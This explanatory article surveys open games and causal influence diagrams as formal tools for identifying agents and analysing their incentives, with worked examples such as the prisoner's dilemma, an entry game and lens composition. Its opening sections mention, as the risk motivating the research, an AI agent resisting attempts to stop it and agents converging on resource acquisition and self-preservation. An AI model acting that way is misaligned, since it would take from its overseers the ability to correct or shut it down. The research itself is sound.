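# Open games, causal influence diagrams and the formal definition of agents and incentives

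## What would a formal definition of an agent be used for?

Open games and causal influence diagrams are two mathematical languages for describing situations in which a person or system makes decisions. An open game is a piece of a game with an interface that lets a modeller join it to other pieces to build a larger game. A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects whose nodes stand for decisions, chance events and utilities, which are quantities the decision-maker wants to be high. Both languages need some notion of an agent. In this literature, an agent is usually a system that behaves as though it were steering the world in some direction. This includes animals, people and organisations, and perhaps some computer programs.

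A formal definition could be used to find out whether and where a system contains an agent, and to work out what a given agent has reason to do, which researchers call analysing its incentives. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues list recognising agents and predicting their behaviour as separate research questions in *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. The two are easy to confuse because the same diagrams are used for both. For example, an economist who models a firm as maximising profit assumes that the firm is an agent and analyses only its incentives.

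People who worry about AI want a way to identify agents because they regard them as a distinct kind of hazard. Everitt and colleagues observe that an asteroid heading for the earth does not resist attempts to deflect it, whereas an AI agent with the wrong goals might resist attempts to stop it. Influence over the world also helps with many goals, so a capable agent could have reason to accumulate it whatever its ultimate goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper, argues that the safest form of AI is strictly non-agentic. To apply that proposal, a regulator would need an agreed test for checking a company's claim that its new system is not an agent. *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, says that a better theory of agency could be used to evaluate whether a model is dangerously agentic and to protect human agency.

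Worry about incentives predates both formalisms. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) traces it to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Omohundro argued that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. His argument is about agents in general, but a designer usually has a narrower question about one system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives two examples. A university wants a program to predict applicants' grades accurately without treating them differently by race or gender. A website wants an algorithm to recommend posts that suit each user, without polarising users to make their clicks easier to predict. In both cases the designer has chosen an objective and wants to know, preferably before training, whether the best way to meet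 it involves something the system should not do.

Formal analysis is attractive here because it can require little information. The method in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses only the structure of the interaction, meaning what can influence what, not the exact probabilities. A designer who is unsure of the structure can repeat the analysis for several possible structures. The evaluation organisation METR asked for such explanations in 2026, when it called for investigations into the "motives" behind AI agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

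Misidentifying the agent in a system can lead to wrong conclusions about the system's incentives. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives an example from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. If a modeller treats the critic as the only agent, the resulting diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, although in any practical sense the whole system is trying to influence both.

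Informal definitions do not help much with cases like this. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, describes agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, which presupposes that we know what the other agents are. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) is stricter. Its minimum requirements are a measurable effect on the environment, the pursuit of goals through multi-step planning, and a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. But the effect must also be meaningful, and two engineers could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether its effect is meaningful. A formal definition at least gives them something to compute, though it may not be the right thing.

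Two lines of research supply most of the formal proposals examined below. A group of computer scientists and economists, including Neil Ghani and Jules Hedges, developed the first open games. In *Compositional Game Theory* (2016), they hoped to make game theory practical for economic models too large for the standard tools. The causal line grew out of conversations in 2019 between Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt about Judea Pearl's causal models. Carey recalls these conversations in the acknowledgements of *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, published the first paper in this line with three co-authors in 2019, and in late 2020 he and Carey founded what became the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose stated purpose is to design safe and fair AI.

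### Four questions for any proposal

Methods differ in whether they find the agent or rely on a person to put it into the model. In a textbook game the modeller starts by listing the players, and in most influence diagrams the modeller draws a node and labels it a decision. This is harmless if the aim is to predict a known agent, but such a model cannot be evidence that the agent exists. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume their causal model without much justification, and they propose an experimental test instead. Under this test, an agent is roughly a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects.

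A test for agency that relies only on watching a system requires the least access, but it is also the weakest. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Relying only on behaviour also risks circularity, because behaviour then becomes the definition of agency as well as the evidence for it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that this would confuse an imitation of agency with the real thing.

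In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square. One version contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The moves alone do not show whether the key was a second goal or only a distraction. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and recovered a coarse map of the maze showing the model's position and the goal. This evidence requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack. An intermediate option is to experiment on the environment, which can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong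 assumptions, such as optimal behaviour, that language models are unlikely to meet.

*What verdict follows for hard cases?* Four of them recur in later sections.

- A rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It is optimal for reducing the flow of water, though only by accident, so a test that merely scores outcomes would count it as an agent.
- A thermostat responds to the temperature of a room. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat will go on switching it on when the room is cold.
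- A trained model has frozen weights: training is over and its parameters no longer change. Training in a different world would have produced a different model, yet the finished one may carry on regardless. Language models complicate matters, because a prompt can teach them something new while the weights stay fixed.
- A firm sets its prices to maximise profit and would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. But it consists of people, who are agents already.

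A yes or no may be the wrong form of answer for some of these. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. They rank AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, above humans in how coherently it pursues its goal but far below them in the range of things it can do.

If Abel and colleagues are right, whether a system counts as an agent depends entirely on the modeller's choices. In their account, an agent must have a boundary, originate its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition requires an arbitrary choice by the observer, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the choice of boundary, since we may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The choice of goal is similar, because even a broken thermostat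 that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees". MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency is similarly relative in their own models. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model whose only variables are the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around the garden.

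The argument for frame-dependence is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a rigorous definition of a frame and a proof to later work. Frame-dependence need not make a definition of agency useless, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and people measure it easily once they agree on one. The practical worry is that two careful modellers could choose different variables for the same AI system and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is an agent, or that a developer could choose the variables that give the conclusion it prefers.

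### Games

A game, in game theory, consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan. If I choose between two moves after seeing which of two moves you made, I have four strategies: always make the first move, always make the second, copy you, or do the opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma both players move at once, so a strategy is just a choice to cooperate or defect. Ghani and colleagues use these payoffs, with player 1's first in each pair:

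| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **Player 1 defects** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is the best response either way, and the same holds for player 2. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The only equilibrium here is for both to defect, at (1, 1), although both would prefer (2, 2). A single agent choosing both moves would cooperate. Two maximising players need not behave like one maximising agent, which is one reason it matters what a modeller counts as one agent.

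### Categories and string diagrams

Category theory studies how things compose. A category has objects and arrows between them, called morphisms. In the most familiar example, the objects are sets and the morphisms are functions. Let *f*: *X* → *Y* convert a price in dollars to a price in euros, and let *g*: *Y* → *Z* give the tax due on a price in euros. Composing them gives *g* ∘ *f*: *X* → *Z*, which takes a price in dollars and gives the tax due. This works only because *g* accepts the type of output that *f* produces. Every object must also have an identity morphism, which leaves any morphism it is composed with unchanged, and the grouping of morphisms in a composite must not matter: *h* ∘ (*g* ∘ *f*) = (*h* ∘ *g*) ∘ *f*.

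A monoidal category adds parallel composition. Two morphisms *f*: *X* → *Y* and *f*′: *X*′ → *Y*′ combine into *f* ⊗ *f*′: *X* ⊗ *X*′ → *Y* ⊗ *Y*′, and their types need not match. Ghani and colleagues borrow the idea from research on open systems that a morphism can represent a whole system, while the objects at its two ends represent its boundaries with its surroundings. A closed system, such as the prisoner's dilemma above, has nothing left to connect, so it is a morphism from a trivial boundary to itself.

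A string diagram draws each morphism as a box and each object as a wire. Joining the output wire of one box to the input wire of another composes them in sequence, and stacking one box above another composes them in parallel. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, stress that these diagrams are formal expressions, as exact as a line of algebra and sometimes more informative. For example, the term *f*(*g*(*x*), *g*(*x*), *y*) can be drawn with a diagram that copies *x* and runs *g* twice, or with one that runs *g* once and copies the result. The algebra is the same for both, but the difference matters if *g* takes a lot of computation.

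### Causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each fixed by an equation in its direct causes and some random noise. Everitt and colleagues describe the recommendation example with three variables: the post shown (*D*), the user's opinion (*O*) and the clicks (*U*). Here is a toy version. Let *D* be 1 for a political post and 0 for any other. Let the noise *E* be 1 for the 30% of users who already hold strong political opinions and 0 for the rest. The equations are

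*O* = max(*D*, *E*)

*U* = 1 if *D* = *O*, and 0 otherwise.

A political post leaves every user with strong opinions, and users click on whatever matches their opinions. A political post gets a click every time, and any other post gets one 70% of the time.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Under the intervention do(*O* = 0), no user has strong opinions, whichever post they see, and political posts get no clicks. Observational data could not have shown this, because every user with *O* = 0 in those data saw a non-political post.

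A directed path is a route through the causal graph that follows the arrows. The toy model has two directed paths from post to clicks, *D* → *U* and *D* → *O* → *U*. An intervention on a variable can affect only variables reachable from it by a directed path, so the graph alone can rule out influence where there is no path. A path shows only that influence is possible, and the amount depends on the equations. If a political post left opinions unchanged, only the 30% would click on it. The other 70% of its clicks come through *O*, the route the website's designers wanted to close.

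## How does an open game build a large game out of small ones?

An open game can be combined with others because it specifies which strategies are best responses in every environment the game could be part of, including ones the modeller has not thought of yet. An ordinary payoff table, like the one for the prisoner's dilemma, lacks this information and describes a complete game, with no place to attach another. We also cannot solve small games separately and combine the solutions, because the equilibria of the parts do not determine the equilibria of the whole. Two people who play the prisoner's dilemma once will both defect, but Ghani and colleagues point out that selfish players can sustain cooperation if they repeat the game indefinitely.

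### The definition

The interface of an open game *G*: (*X*, *S*) → (*Y*, *R*) consists of four sets. *X* contains the observations that players in the game can make, and *Y* contains the moves that come out of it. *R* contains what the game can receive back as a result of its moves, usually numbers that represent utility. *S* contains what the game can pass back to its surroundings, which Ghani and colleagues call coutility. Elements of *X* and *Y* travel forwards in time, while elements of *R* and *S* travel backwards, in the sense that players reason about these future values before they move.

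The game itself has four components:

- a set Σ of strategy profiles, each of which contains a strategy for every player in the game
- a play function *P*: Σ × *X* → *Y*, which takes a strategy profile and an observation and gives the resulting move
- a coplay function *C*: Σ × *X* × *R* → *S*, which takes a strategy profile, an observation and a returned value and gives the coutility
- a best-response function *B*, which gives a relation between strategy profiles for every context.

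A context is a pair (*x*, *k*). The state *x* ∈ *X* summarises what has happened so far. The continuation *k*: *Y* → *R* summarises what will happen next by giving the value each possible move would return. If (*σ*, *σ*′) is in *B*(*x*, *k*), then *σ*′ is a best response in that context when everyone else plays according to *σ*. A profile *σ* is an equilibrium if it is a best response to itself.

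A single open game can contain several players. Suppose one player observes *x* and chooses *a*, and another observes *x* and *a* and chooses *b*. A strategy profile is then a pair of functions (*σ*₁, *σ*₂), and the play function gives the moves *a* = *σ*₁(*x*) and *b* = *σ*₂(*x*, *a*).

Coutility is the least familiar part of the definition, and Ghani and colleagues explain it with an example. Suppose you have had a bonus and want a bottle of champagne. If you buy the bottle yourself, you receive the utility directly. If you instead give the money to a friend who knows about champagne, your friend observes the money (*X*), and their move is to go to a particular shop (*Y*). The shop supplies a bottle (*R*), and your friend hands a bottle to you (*S*). Your friend's coutility is your utility. The coplay function describes the handover, which can depend on how much money you gave and on your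 friend's strategy. *S* need not contain numbers, and here it could be a set of wines.

### Lenses

Fixing a strategy profile turns the play function into a function *X* → *Y* and the coplay function into a function *X* × *R* → *S*. Such a pair of functions is called a lens from (*X*, *S*) to (*Y*, *R*), so an open game is a family of lenses, one for each strategy profile, together with the best-response function. Programmers already used lenses to read and update parts of data structures. The computer scientist Jeremy Gibbons noticed the connection only after Ghani and colleagues had developed open games.

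In a 2018 talk, Hedges gave an example without a game, in which an agent with a fixed policy moves from one state to the next, collecting a reward. The forward function gives the next state. The backward function takes the value of the next state, multiplies it by a discount factor, and adds the reward. If the reward is 3, the discount factor is 0.9 and the next state is worth 10, the current state is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.

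To compose two lenses, we run both forward functions and then both backward functions in the opposite order. Suppose the agent collects 3 on one step and 5 on the next, and ends in a state worth 10. The state in the middle is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so the starting state is worth 3 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.6. In symbols, if the lenses are (*v*₁, *u*₁) and (*v*₂, *u*₂), the composite takes *x* forwards to *v*₂(*v*₁(*x*)) and takes *q* backwards to *u*₁(*x*, *u*₂(*v*₁(*x*), *q*)). The backward part includes *v*₁(*x*) because *u*₂ depends on the state in which the second step starts.

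The two parts of a context, the state and the continuation, are also lenses. Let 1 be a set with a single element, so that a wire labelled 1 carries no information. A state *x* is a lens from (1, 1) to (*X*, *S*), and a continuation *k* is a lens from (*Y*, *R*) to (1, 1). Putting a game into a context then means composing it with *x* and *k*, which leaves no loose wires at either end.

### Goals as selection functions

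The definition of an open game does not require anybody to maximise anything. A player's goal enters through a selection function, which takes a continuation and returns the set of acceptable moves. Ghani and colleagues use three:

argmax(*k*) = the set of *y* such that *k*(*y*) ≥ *k*(*y*′) for every move *y*′

fix(*k*) = the set of *y* such that *y* = *k*(*y*)

anti-fix(*k*) = the set of *y* such that *y* ≠ *k*(*y*)

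A player who uses fix wants the outcome to match their own move, and a player who uses anti-fix wants them to differ. Suppose two people choose between meeting places *A* and *B*, and the outcome for each is where the other one goes. If the other person goes to *B*, the continuation *k* satisfies *k*(*A*) = *k*(*B*) = *B*.

| Selection function | Acceptable moves if the other person goes to *B* | Equilibria if both people use it |
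|---|---|---|
| argmax, with any ranking of *A* and *B* | *A* and *B* | all four pairs |
| fix | *B* | (*A*, *A*) and (*B*, *B*) |
| anti-fix | *A* | (*A*, *B*) and (*B*, *A*) |

The maximiser is indifferent because its move does not affect where the other person goes. If one person uses fix and the other uses anti-fix, there is no equilibrium, since one of them always wants to move.

*Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (Hedges, Shprits and colleagues, 2016) uses fix to model a judge in a beauty contest who wants to vote for the winner. The function *k*(*y*) gives the contestant who wins if the judge votes for *y*. If two other judges have split their votes between *A* and *B*, either vote is acceptable, because the judge's choice will win. If both others have voted for *A*, only *A* is acceptable.

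We could also model the person who uses fix as a maximiser who gets 1 for meeting the other person and 0 otherwise. Ghani and colleagues show that this gives the same best responses in the meeting game, so someone who watched only that game could not tell the two goals apart. But if the outcome were always the opposite of the player's move, fix would return no acceptable moves, whereas the maximiser would get 0 either way and accept both. A selection function thus contains more information about a goal than we can learn from behaviour in any single game.

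### The smallest pieces

*Towards compositional game theory*, Hedges's doctoral thesis, treats players, payoff functions and whole games as the same kind of object. The most important basic piece is the decision, an open game of type (*X*, 1) → (*Y*, ℝ) in which one player observes an element of *X* and chooses an element of *Y*. Its strategies are the functions from *X* to *Y*. Its play function applies the strategy to the observation, so *P*(*σ*, *x*) = *σ*(*x*), and its coplay function returns no information. A strategy *σ*′ is a best response in the context (*x*, *k*) if *σ*′(*x*) is in argmax(*k*). For a player with another kind of goal, we replace argmax with another selection function.

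A plain function *f*: *X* → *Y* is also an open game. It can carry information forwards, for example by computing a price from a quantity, or carry values backwards.

The remaining basic piece is the counit, of type (*X*, *X*) → (1, 1), which takes a value travelling forwards and sends it back. Players need it to receive their payoffs. A payoff function computes numbers from moves, so its results travel forwards, and the counit returns them to the players as utility. In a string diagram, the counit is a wire that bends back on itself. No natural piece bends a wire the other way, because it would have to supply a value before anything had produced it.

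Plain functions and counits are strategically trivial, meaning they have exactly one strategy, which is in equilibrium in every context. Ghani and colleagues justify the equilibrium condition by saying that a strategy profile should fail to be an equilibrium only because some player has an incentive to deviate. A piece with no players should therefore never be the cause. Hedges calls such pieces zero-player games, and they correspond exactly to lenses.

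Whether a component is strategically trivial depends on how the modeller describes it. We could model a thermostat as a plain function from temperatures to "on" and "off", or as a decision by a player who wants the room to be comfortable. The two models agree until somebody rewires the heater so that it cools. This changes the continuation, and with it the player's best response, but the plain function stays the same, as a real thermostat's behaviour would. We have to learn how real thermostats behave by experiment, because the algebra of open games allows either model.

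### Joining games in sequence

One open game can follow another if the left-hand side of its interface matches the right-hand side of the other's. Let *G*: (*X*, *S*) → (*Y*, *R*) come before *H*: (*Y*, *R*) → (*Z*, *Q*). Their composite *H* ∘ *G*: (*X*, *S*) → (*Z*, *Q*) works as follows.

1. A strategy profile is a pair (*σ*, *τ*), with *σ* from *G* and *τ* from *H*.
2. To play the composite from state *x*, we play *G* to get a move *y* = *P_G*(*σ*, *x*) and then play *H* from *y* to get *P_H*(*τ*, *y*).
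3. When a value *q* comes back, the coplay function of *H* turns it into *C_H*(*τ*, *y*, *q*). This is the utility of the players in *G*, and the coplay function of *G* turns it into coutility for whatever came before.
4. To find the best responses in a context (*x*, *k*), we work out a separate context for each game. The players in *H* start from the state *P_G*(*σ*, *x*) and face the original continuation *k*. The players in *G* start from *x* and face a new continuation *k*′.

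The new continuation is

*k*′(*y*) = *C_H*(*τ*, *y*, *k*(*P_H*(*τ*, *y*))).

Suppose *G* produces the move *y*. The players in *H* respond according to *τ*, which gives *P_H*(*τ*, *y*). The surroundings return *k*(*P_H*(*τ*, *y*)), and the coplay function of *H* converts this into *k*′(*y*), which is what matters to the players in *G*. We do this for every *y*, including moves that *σ* would never make, because a player has to compare the chosen move with the alternatives. In the language of lenses, *k*′ is *τ* followed by *k*.

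Ghani and colleagues describe a monopolist that sets the price of tyres, after which two rival car manufacturers decide how much to produce. Hedges and colleagues give formulas for a market of this kind. Suppose that the price of the final product is 12 minus total output, that each unit needs one unit of the monopolist's input, and that there are no other costs. If the input costs *p*, the equilibrium is for each manufacturer to order (12 − *p*)/3 units. The monopolist's continuation is therefore

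*k*′(*p*) = 2*p*(12 − *p*)/3.

This is highest at *p* = 6, where the monopolist sells four units and earns 24. At a price of 5 or 7 it would earn about 23.3.

The continuation depends on the manufacturers' whole strategies, not only on what they actually order. At a price of 6, each orders two units. If each planned to order two units *whatever* the price, their orders at 6 would be the same, but the continuation would be *k*′(*p*) = 4*p*, and the monopolist would want to raise the price without limit.

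The monopolist needs no other information about the manufacturers. It couldn't tell two companies from two hundred, or from a government department with a fixed rule, if they all led to the same *k*′. The method could therefore help with large models. A modeller can draw a box around a complicated game and use it through its interface, much as a programmer can use a sorting function without knowing how it works.

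Composition hides the intermediate move *y* from everything after *H*. If a later player's choice or a later payoff function depends on *y*, the modeller has to add a function that copies *y* and send a copy along a separate wire.

Composition of open games also does not quite satisfy the rules of a category. Depending on how we group three games when we compose them, the strategy profiles come out as ((*σ*, *τ*), *υ*) or (*σ*, (*τ*, *υ*)), which contain the same information but are not literally equal. Ghani and colleagues solve this by treating two open games as the same if relabelling the strategies of one turns it into the other. This makes the completed prisoner's dilemma equal to a game in which one player picks the largest of four numbers, because each has four strategy profiles, exactly one of which is always a best response. They regard this as a technicality that a more elaborate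 kind of category avoids, but it shows that we may learn little from a finished open game about how many agents it contains.

### Playing side by side

The parallel composite *G*₁ ⊗ *G*₂ represents two games that take place simultaneously. Strategies, plays and coplays simply form pairs, and the interaction between the games appears only in the best responses. The continuation *k* for the composite takes a pair of moves and returns a pair of values. To get the continuation for *G*₁, we hold the other game's strategy *σ*₂ fixed:

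*k*₁(*y*₁) = the first component of *k*(*y*₁, *P*₂(*σ*₂, *x*₂)).

The continuation for *G*₂ is the same with the roles exchanged.

In the prisoner's dilemma, *G*₁ and *G*₂ are single decisions with nothing to observe, and *k* is the payoff table. Fixing player 2's strategy selects one column of the table, and *k*₁ gives player 1's payoffs in that column. Argmax returns "defect" for either column, and the same holds for player 2 by symmetry, so both players defect in equilibrium.

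Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, summarises this in the equation Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax, and concludes that Nash equilibrium is a derived concept, not a primitive one. This is right in the sense that the definition of a decision involves only one player, but the composition rules introduce the Nash reasoning. Hedges (2017), in *Morphisms of open games*, observes that both rules make the players in each component act as though they know the strategies in the other. Choosing these rules therefore involves a substantial assumption about how agents reason about each other.

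Two theorems show that the construction agrees with ordinary game theory. Ghani and colleagues compose *n* decisions in parallel, with no player observing anything, and take a payoff function *q* as the continuation. The composite then has the same strategy profiles and best responses as the simultaneous game with payoffs *q*. The second theorem gives the same result for *n*-player sequential games in which each player observes every earlier move, but only if a different player moves at each stage and the available moves do not depend on what happened earlier. Since the best responses match in both cases, the Nash equilibria do too.

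In the 2018 talk, Hedges announced the broader result that open games with no loose wires, built from decisions and zero-player games by finitely many compositions, correspond to game trees of finite depth. These include trees in which players do not observe everything. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency (2021)* later gave a translation for games of this kind, after adding an explicit notion of a player, which the original definition lacks.

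Besides recovering familiar equilibria, open games let a modeller build up approximate solutions in the same way as exact ones. Ghani counts a move as optimal to within *ε* if it is exactly optimal for some continuation whose values differ from the true ones by at most *ε*. A maximiser who plays such a move loses at most 2*ε* compared with the best move. If two games run in parallel and it is always possible to tell whether two moves are equal, then approximating the whole is the same as approximating each part. For games in sequence, every approximate equilibrium of the whole comes from approximate versions of the parts, provided the lenses do not magnify differences in payoffs on the way back. Ghani thinks a proof of the converse is unlikely.

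String diagrams are more useful for building games than for solving them. Hedges calls it a "common (and reasonable)" complaint that a diagram gives no information about a game's equilibria. Finding them still requires calculating the best-response relation, which is tedious by hand. By 2016, Hedges and colleagues were using a prototype Haskell program to check their calculations.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

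A small example shows a weakness of sequential composition. An incumbent firm has a market to itself, and a second firm, the entrant, chooses whether to enter. The incumbent observes this choice and, if the entrant enters, either fights it with low prices or accommodates it. The payoffs, with the entrant's first, are (0, 2) if the entrant stays out, (−1, −1) if it enters and the incumbent fights, and (1, 1) if it enters and the incumbent accommodates it.

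Let *G* be the entrant's decision, and let *H* contain everything else: the incumbent's decision, the payoff function and the wires that return the payoffs. Nothing comes after *H*, so *k* carries no information, and *k*′(*y*) is the entrant's payoff when it plays *y* and the incumbent follows *τ*. The incumbent's plan for the case where the entrant stays out doesn't affect any payoffs, so we need to consider only two strategies for the incumbent.

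| Incumbent's strategy *τ* | *k*′(stay out) | *k*′(enter) | Entrant's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight if entered | 0 | −1 | Stay out |
| Accommodate if entered | 0 | 1 | Enter |

The profile "stay out, fight if entered" is an equilibrium. The entrant's strategy is a best response because staying out gives it 0, while entering would give it −1. The composition rule tests the incumbent's strategy at the state *P_G*(*σ*, *x*), which is the move the entrant actually makes. Since the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it had planned, so "fight if entered" also counts as a best response.

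Yet the threat is not credible, because if the entrant did come in, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating. The plan to fight affects the entrant through *k*′(enter), but the rule doesn't check whether fighting would be the incumbent's better choice after entry. The profile "enter, accommodate if entered" also passes, and there the rule does check the incumbent's plan, because the entrant enters. The other two combinations fail because the entrant would do better by switching.

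This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns Nash equilibria, because "stay out, fight if entered" is a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary entry game. Economists usually exclude such threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The difference matters a great deal for predicting what an agent would do in unusual circumstances.

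The most direct fix is to change the composition rule. In Hedges and colleagues' 2016 version, *τ* must be in equilibrium after *every* strategy the players in *G* could have used. The incumbent's plan must then be good after entry too, which rules out the threat to fight. But a stricter rule may not support string diagrams. Hedges reports that a modified rule for subgame perfection in his thesis did not, because it failed to form a symmetric monoidal category together with parallel composition.

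*A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) instead adds an operation that takes a set *A* of earlier moves and a game *H* and constructs a game *A* → *H*. A strategy for *A* → *H* assigns a strategy for *H* to each move in *A*, and it is optimal only if every assigned strategy is optimal. In the entry game, *A* contains "stay out" and "enter", and a strategy that assigns "fight" to "enter" is not optimal. The paper uses this operation to build infinitely repeated games, in which a strategy specifies what to do in the next round for every possible list of past moves.

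### What morphisms between games add

Hedges keeps the composition rule but changes what counts as a solution. So far open games have been the arrows of a category, but Hedges also defines morphisms between open games. Each morphism consists of a function between the sets of strategy profiles and a pair of lenses between the interfaces, and it must preserve best responses. Crucially, the lenses run in the opposite direction to the morphism.

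In many categories, the morphisms from a trivial object into a larger one pick out the larger object's interesting elements. For open games, a morphism from the trivial game into *G* amounts to a strategy profile *σ* and a continuation *k* such that *σ* is in equilibrium for *k* whatever the starting state. Hedges calls this a state of the game, but it has nothing to do with the state *x* in a context, so I will call it a robust equilibrium.

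Robust equilibria combine in sequence. If *τ* is a robust equilibrium of *H* for the continuation *k*, and *σ* is one of *G* for the continuation *k*′ that *τ* produces, then (*σ*, *τ*) is a robust equilibrium of *H* ∘ *G*. This resembles backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first. However, some robust equilibria of the composite do not break down into robust equilibria of the parts. Hedges proves that, in a sequential game, the robust equilibria of the whole are exactly the Nash equilibria, and the ones that do break down are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria.

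In the entry game, both equilibria are robust equilibria of the whole, since the whole game has only one starting state. "Accommodate if entered" is also a robust equilibrium of *H*, because it is a best response whether the entrant stays out or comes in. "Fight if entered" is not, so the profile that relies on it cannot be split into robust equilibria of the smaller games. The same open game therefore supports both solution concepts, and a modeller can decide afterwards whether to allow threats that nobody would carry out. Ordinary game theory also separates the description of a game from its analysis.

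Hedges's own entry game is slightly harder, because after entry the entrant and the incumbent choose simultaneously whether to fight. This second stage exists only if the entrant comes in, so the game does not fit the theorem about sequential games. Hedges therefore introduces an operation that combines two games and lets the earlier move determine which one the players face. If both firms accommodate, the entrant gets 3, compared with 0 for staying out. The game has three Nash equilibria, and only "enter, then both accommodate" breaks down into robust equilibria of its stages. This agrees with the usual analysis, but it is one worked example, and the proof covers only the simpler class of games.

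### Chance, mixed strategies and private information

Ghani and colleagues restricted their 2018 theory to pure strategies, in which players do not randomise. This leaves out many ordinary situations, such as a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball is going, and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side. Neither can settle on one side, because the opponent would exploit it. The only equilibrium is for both to choose left or right with equal probability, so the game has no equilibrium in the original theory.

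Adding probability is hard because of how lenses compose. The backward part of a composite lens recomputes the intermediate move *y* from the observation *x*. If chance affects *y*, the recomputed move could differ from the one that actually occurred. The more general lenses that Hedges presented in 2018 avoid this by keeping a record of the forward step for the backward step to use.

The original theory also leaves out games with private information, such as one in which a firm knows its own costs but its rivals can only guess them. In 2018, Hedges described the work on these games as "unexpectedly hard". Joe Bolt, Hedges and Philipp Zahn eventually published a version of the theory that covers them in *Bayesian open games*, which the University of Strathclyde lists as a 2023 paper.

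## Where are the players in an open game?

The definition of an open game does not include players, so a reader has to learn how many there are from the diagram or the modeller. In *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Matteo Capucci and three co-authors acknowledged that open games had so far lacked an explicit notion of player, and that this made them harder to relate to the rest of game theory.

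This is why the prisoner's dilemma equals a one-player game with four options, an equality that Ghani and colleagues regard as a technicality. A more elaborate kind of category avoids the equality, but the relabelling that matches the two games' strategies still exists there. The games therefore remain isomorphic, meaning that they agree on everything included in the definition. A completed open game no longer contains its payoffs, and without them we cannot see that two people ended up worse off than they needed to be.

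The original theory also cannot express that one player makes several decisions. Each decision has its own maximiser, so a chess player who makes forty moves becomes forty agents with the same goal. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) describes this as conflating agents with decisions.

### Separating the rules from the goals

The 2021 repair divides a game into an arena, which contains the rules and the flow of information, and the players' goals. An arena is a parametrised lens: a lens with an extra port, usually drawn on top, through which strategies enter and rewards leave. If Σ is the set of strategy profiles and *W* is the set of rewards, an arena with the interface (*X*, *S*) → (*Y*, *R*) consists of two functions:

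play: Σ × *X* → *Y*

coplay: Σ × *X* × *R* → *W* × *S*

The play function is unchanged. The coplay function now returns both a coutility for whatever came earlier and a reward for the players inside the game. The original definition left these rewards implicit in the best-response relation.

A selection function *ε* then specifies the goals. It works as it did for single decisions, except that the options are now whole strategies. To find the equilibria in a context (*x*, *k*), we plug *x* and *k* into the two sides of the arena, which leaves a function from Σ to *W* that gives the rewards for each strategy profile. The equilibria are the profiles that *ε* returns when applied to this function.

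If there are several players, each has a separate set of strategies, set of rewards and selection function. An operation called the Nash product joins the selection functions together. For two players, let *f*₁ and *f*₂ give their rewards. Then

(*ε*₁ ⊠ *ε*₂)(*f*) = the set of (*σ*₁, *σ*₂) such that *σ*₁ ∈ *ε*₁(*f*₁(−, *σ*₂)) and *σ*₂ ∈ *ε*₂(*f*₂(*σ*₁, −)).

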